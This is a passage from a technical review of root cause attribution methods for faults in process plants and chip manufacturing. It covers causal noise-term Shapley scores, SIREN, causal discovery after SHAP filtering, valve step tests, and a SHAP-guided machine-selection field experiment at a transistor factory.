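Budhathoki and colleagues assume that the causal graph and the equations are known, that the graph has no loops, and that the noise terms are independent and can be recovered from the readings. Plants can violate all of these assumptions.

If A in the chain above is not recorded, B has no parent and its noise term becomes 3.5, so the method attributes the fault to B. This is still useful because B is the recorded variable nearest to the disturbance. But if the missing variable affects both B and C directly, both have abnormal noise terms and the method divides the attribution between them.

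A faulty sensor causes a different error. Suppose the thermometer at A drifts to 3 while the true temperatures stay at 0. The readings are (3, 0, 0), and subtraction gives noise terms of 3, −3 and 0. In standard deviations these are 3, −6 and 0, so B looks like the source although nothing at B has changed. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) covers the difference between a wrong reading and a real change.

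The fault can also lie in a link between variables. When a heat exchanger fouls, the same temperature difference transfers less heat, so the equation relating the two changes. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) notes that the method of Budhathoki and colleagues assumes the links are sound, and presents a method that also scores changes in the links. With additive noise, a changed link would show up in the noise term of the variable it leads to, so an engineer using the earlier method might still look in roughly the right place.

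Faults also push variables beyond the range of the data used to fit the equations. Suppose B follows A up to 2 and then levels off, which normal data rarely show. When A reaches 3, a fitted straight line predicts B = 3 but the reading is 2, so B gets a noise term of −1, or two standard deviations, even though B has no fault. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (2024) treats this as a basic statistical weakness, because there are often only one or a few samples of a fault. It proposes simpler methods that look for a single dominant root cause.

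Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers*, address the equations and the cost of Shapley values. Their method, SIREN, works in four steps:

1. Fit a neural network to predict each variable from its parents.
2. Subtract the predictions to get the noise terms.
3. Train further networks to estimate how quickly the probability of each noise term changes as its value changes.
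4. Move the abnormal noise terms back towards normal values in small random steps, and add up each term's effect on the outlier score along the way.

The last step resembles integrated gradients, but it follows paths guided by the normal data instead of a straight line. SIREN also lets the size of the noise depend on the parents, for example when a flow fluctuates more at high load.

Nguyen and colleagues scored rankings out of 100, giving less credit the lower a true cause appeared. For the supply chain, the table shows only the result for first place.

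| Simulated system | Distance from normal | Noise-term Shapley values | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random causal graphs | 41.6 | 58.6 | **85.0** |
| Online shop | 43.8 | **92.2** | 92.1 |
| Supply chain | 53.5 | 77.0 | **92.7** |

The Shapley method used linear equations. It performed as well as SIREN on the online shop, where the relations are linear, but much worse on the random graphs, where they are nonlinear. Much of SIREN's advantage may therefore come from better equations. Both methods beat a ranking by distance from normal, so a correct causal graph is valuable. But the researchers supplied that graph, it contained no loops, and none of the systems was a process plant.

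### Causal discovery after a SHAP filter

Few plants have a complete causal graph, so dos Santos and colleagues tried to infer one by running five causal discovery algorithms on the ten Tennessee Eastman variables kept by their SHAP filter. Three of the algorithms, PC, FCI and RFCI, look for variables that remain related after accounting for others. LiNGAM uses the shape of the noise distribution to find the direction of each causal link, and NOTEARS searches for the loop-free graph that best fits the data.

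They report that the graphs "align strikingly with SHAP's findings", with the cooling-water valves and the stripper prominent in both. Some of this agreement is guaranteed because the algorithms received only SHAP's top ten variables and could not find an important one outside that list. Both steps also used the same data, so a symptom variable that closely follows the faults is likely to have both a high SHAP score and an arrow to the fault.

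The five graphs also differ on where the fault starts. PC's graph has the stripper's outflow at the root, while NOTEARS's has the command to the reactor's cooling-water valve. In LiNGAM's graph, the stripper temperature has the strongest direct effect on the fault, and in RFCI's, the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water comes directly before it. Each graph also has a single "fault" node, although the simulator has 20 disturbances with different origins.

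A more independent check would be to run the discovery algorithms on all 52 variables and count how many of the ten most connected ones are also in SHAP's top ten. About two would overlap by chance (10 × 10/52). dos Santos and colleagues ran RFCI on all 52, but used the graph only to show that it was too tangled to read.

Filtering can also create false arrows. Suppose a cause A has variance 1 and affects two symptoms, B = A + N_B and C = A + N_C, each with a noise variance of 0.25. B and C then have a correlation of 0.8. If A is in the data, an algorithm can find that B and C are unrelated once A is known, and it draws no arrow between them. If the SHAP filter has removed A, PC, LiNGAM and NOTEARS tend to connect B and C directly, because they assume that there are no hidden common causes.

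FCI and RFCI can mark such a pair with a two-headed arrow, which means the two variables may share a hidden cause. Dos Santos and colleagues found these arrows between the two cooling-water valves and between the condenser's valve and the stripper's outflow, and took them as signs of feedback loops. The more standard interpretation is that a shared cause is missing from the data, as most of the simulator's disturbances are. To reduce the risk of leaving out a shared cause, an engineer could use the plant diagram to add every variable directly upstream of the ten before running the algorithms.

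### Using similar states or production order

Some methods need less causal knowledge. The similar-state method of Mishra and colleagues changes only the baseline. To score a sensor, it ignores that sensor and searches the normal data for the K periods in which all the others behaved most like they do now. It then inserts the sensor's values from those periods:

score of sensor j = average over K periods of [ f(current data) − f(current data with sensor j replaced) ]

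In the main tests, K was 3, and an autoencoder compressed each period to eight numbers before the search. The search avoids comparing a plant at high load with an average over all loads. The method's top three contained almost twice as many of the altered SWaT signals as AERCA's top three. It took about 22 seconds per window, compared with 19 for Kernel SHAP.

Mishra and colleagues also applied the method to a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers judged that it had found the correct group of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they evaluated. The method also recovered sensors that the researchers had artificially disturbed. These results are encouraging, but the paper gives no success rate for the furnace, and the engineers had already seen the heatmaps when they judged whether the method was right.

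The method still does not distinguish a cause from a controller's response. In Fault 4, once the controller has settled, the most similar normal periods have ordinary temperatures and a valve command near 41.1%, so the valve would again rank high.

In chip making, the order of production provides some causal information, since a later step cannot have damaged a wafer earlier. Miyaguchi and colleagues build this order into the trajectory Shapley score:

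sᵢ = f(measurements 1 to i, baseline for the rest) − f(measurements 1 to i − 1, baseline for the rest)

They applied it to 572 wafers, about half of which had a particular defect. Each wafer had 23,498 possible measurements, but 94% of the values were missing because factories measure only a sample of wafers at each step. They filled the gaps with values from wafers that had shared production steps in the same lot, which raised the share of defective wafers the classifier caught from 75% to 80%.

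For some wafers, the running total of scores jumped at particular steps, months before the final inspection. Miyaguchi and colleagues describe these steps as *potential* root causes and report no test that confirmed any of them. Scoring the steps in order can also mislead when two steps interact. If a defect appears only when steps 3 and 7 both go wrong, step 3 scores zero and step 7 is assigned the entire score.

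### Tests on the equipment

A physical test can provide information that the recorded data lack. The cheapest test is to check a sensor against a second instrument, a portable gauge or a mass balance. If a suspect thermometer agrees with a portable one, the temperature probably did change.

To test a valve, an engineer can change its command by a small step and see whether the flow follows. Suppose the step should change the flow by 2% and single flow readings vary by 1%. With 20 independent readings before the step and 20 after, the uncertainty of the difference is 1% × √(2/20) = 0.32%, so a sound valve is easy to recognise. The engineer has to agree limits with the operators before the test. For a reactor that produces heat, a small step towards more cooling is usually safer than a step towards less, but too much cooling can also upset the reaction.

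This test could separate the two cooling faults that give similar rankings. If the flow follows the command, the valve works, and the next thing to check is the supply water's temperature. If the flow stays the same and then jumps, the valve is sticking. The standard Tennessee Eastman signals do not include this flow, so someone would have to read a local meter or watch the valve stem.

The engineer can test the valve by checking whether it does what its command requires. If the reactor cools when the valve opens, this only shows that the valve affects the temperature, which it would do whether or not it was faulty. The engineer can test other candidates by restoring the suspected condition and seeing whether the fault disappears.

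Inspection, such as opening a heat exchanger to look for deposits, can give the clearest answer but may require a shutdown. If only one candidate can be at fault and each check is conclusive, it is fastest on average to check candidates in order of probability divided by checking time, highest first. Suppose a valve has a 40% chance of being the cause and takes 20 minutes to test, while a thermometer has a 20% chance and takes 2 minutes. Starting with the valve takes 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 21.2 minutes on average, while starting with the thermometer takes 2 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 minutes, so the thermometer should come first even though it is less likely to be the cause. Attribution scores can help estimate the probabilities, but they are not probabilities themselves.

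### A field experiment in chip making

The best evidence for using attributions to choose what to test comes from a Hitachi ABB Power Grids factory in Switzerland. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) analysed 1,197 batches of transistor chips, each with 3,614 measurements from 200 production processes. They trained a model to predict each batch's yield, the share of chips that pass the final test, rescaled so that the worst batch scores 0 and the best 100.

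Senoner and colleagues averaged the absolute SHAP scores of each measurement over the batches, then added up the averages within each process. An implantation process had the highest total, 4.18, followed by an etching process with 2.30. The engineers could not adjust the measured quantities directly, but they could choose which machine carried out each process. The researchers therefore averaged the signed scores for each machine and selected the best machine for each of the two processes.

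The company then tested the choice on a new batch. It divided 24 wafers into four groups of six and treated them identically except at these two processes:

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | 38.2 |
| Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | 50.6 |
| Lowest-scoring | Highest-scoring | 85.7 |
| Highest-scoring | Highest-scoring | **86.0** |

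The rise from 38.2 to 86.0 compares the worst machines with the best, so it overstates the practical gain. The average historical batch already scored 82.1, and relative to that average the two changes reduced the yield loss by 21.7%. The company later used the method on another product and changed two etching processes, after which the yield loss fell by 51.3%. This figure compares the months before and after the change, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

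The SHAP attributions narrowed 200 processes to two, which made it practical to run an experiment and look for an explanation. They did not identify the physical causes. After the experiment, the factory's experts suggested that the poor implantation machines contaminated the wafers with particles and that the loading mechanism of some etching machines scratched them.

Senoner and colleagues tried a simpler method, a lasso, which selected one measurement from the implantation process and none from etching, the more important process. However, they did not test any lower-ranked processes in their experiment, so it does not show that SHAP found the best two.

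The setting was also much more favourable to attribution than a chemical plant with a fault. The model predicted final yield from earlier production conditions, so its inputs included causes of the output. In most fault diagnosis, the inputs are themselves effects of the fault. The yield also could not change earlier measurements on the same wafer, whereas a controller in a reactor adjusts the inputs in response to the output.

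Even here, the ranking put the less effective change first. Changing the top-ranked implantation process alone raised the yield by 12.4 points, while changing the etching process alone raised it by 47.5. Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used the poor implantation machines more often, which raised that process's average score over the historical batches. If the company had tested only the top-ranked process, the yield on these wafers would have been 50.6 instead of 86.0.
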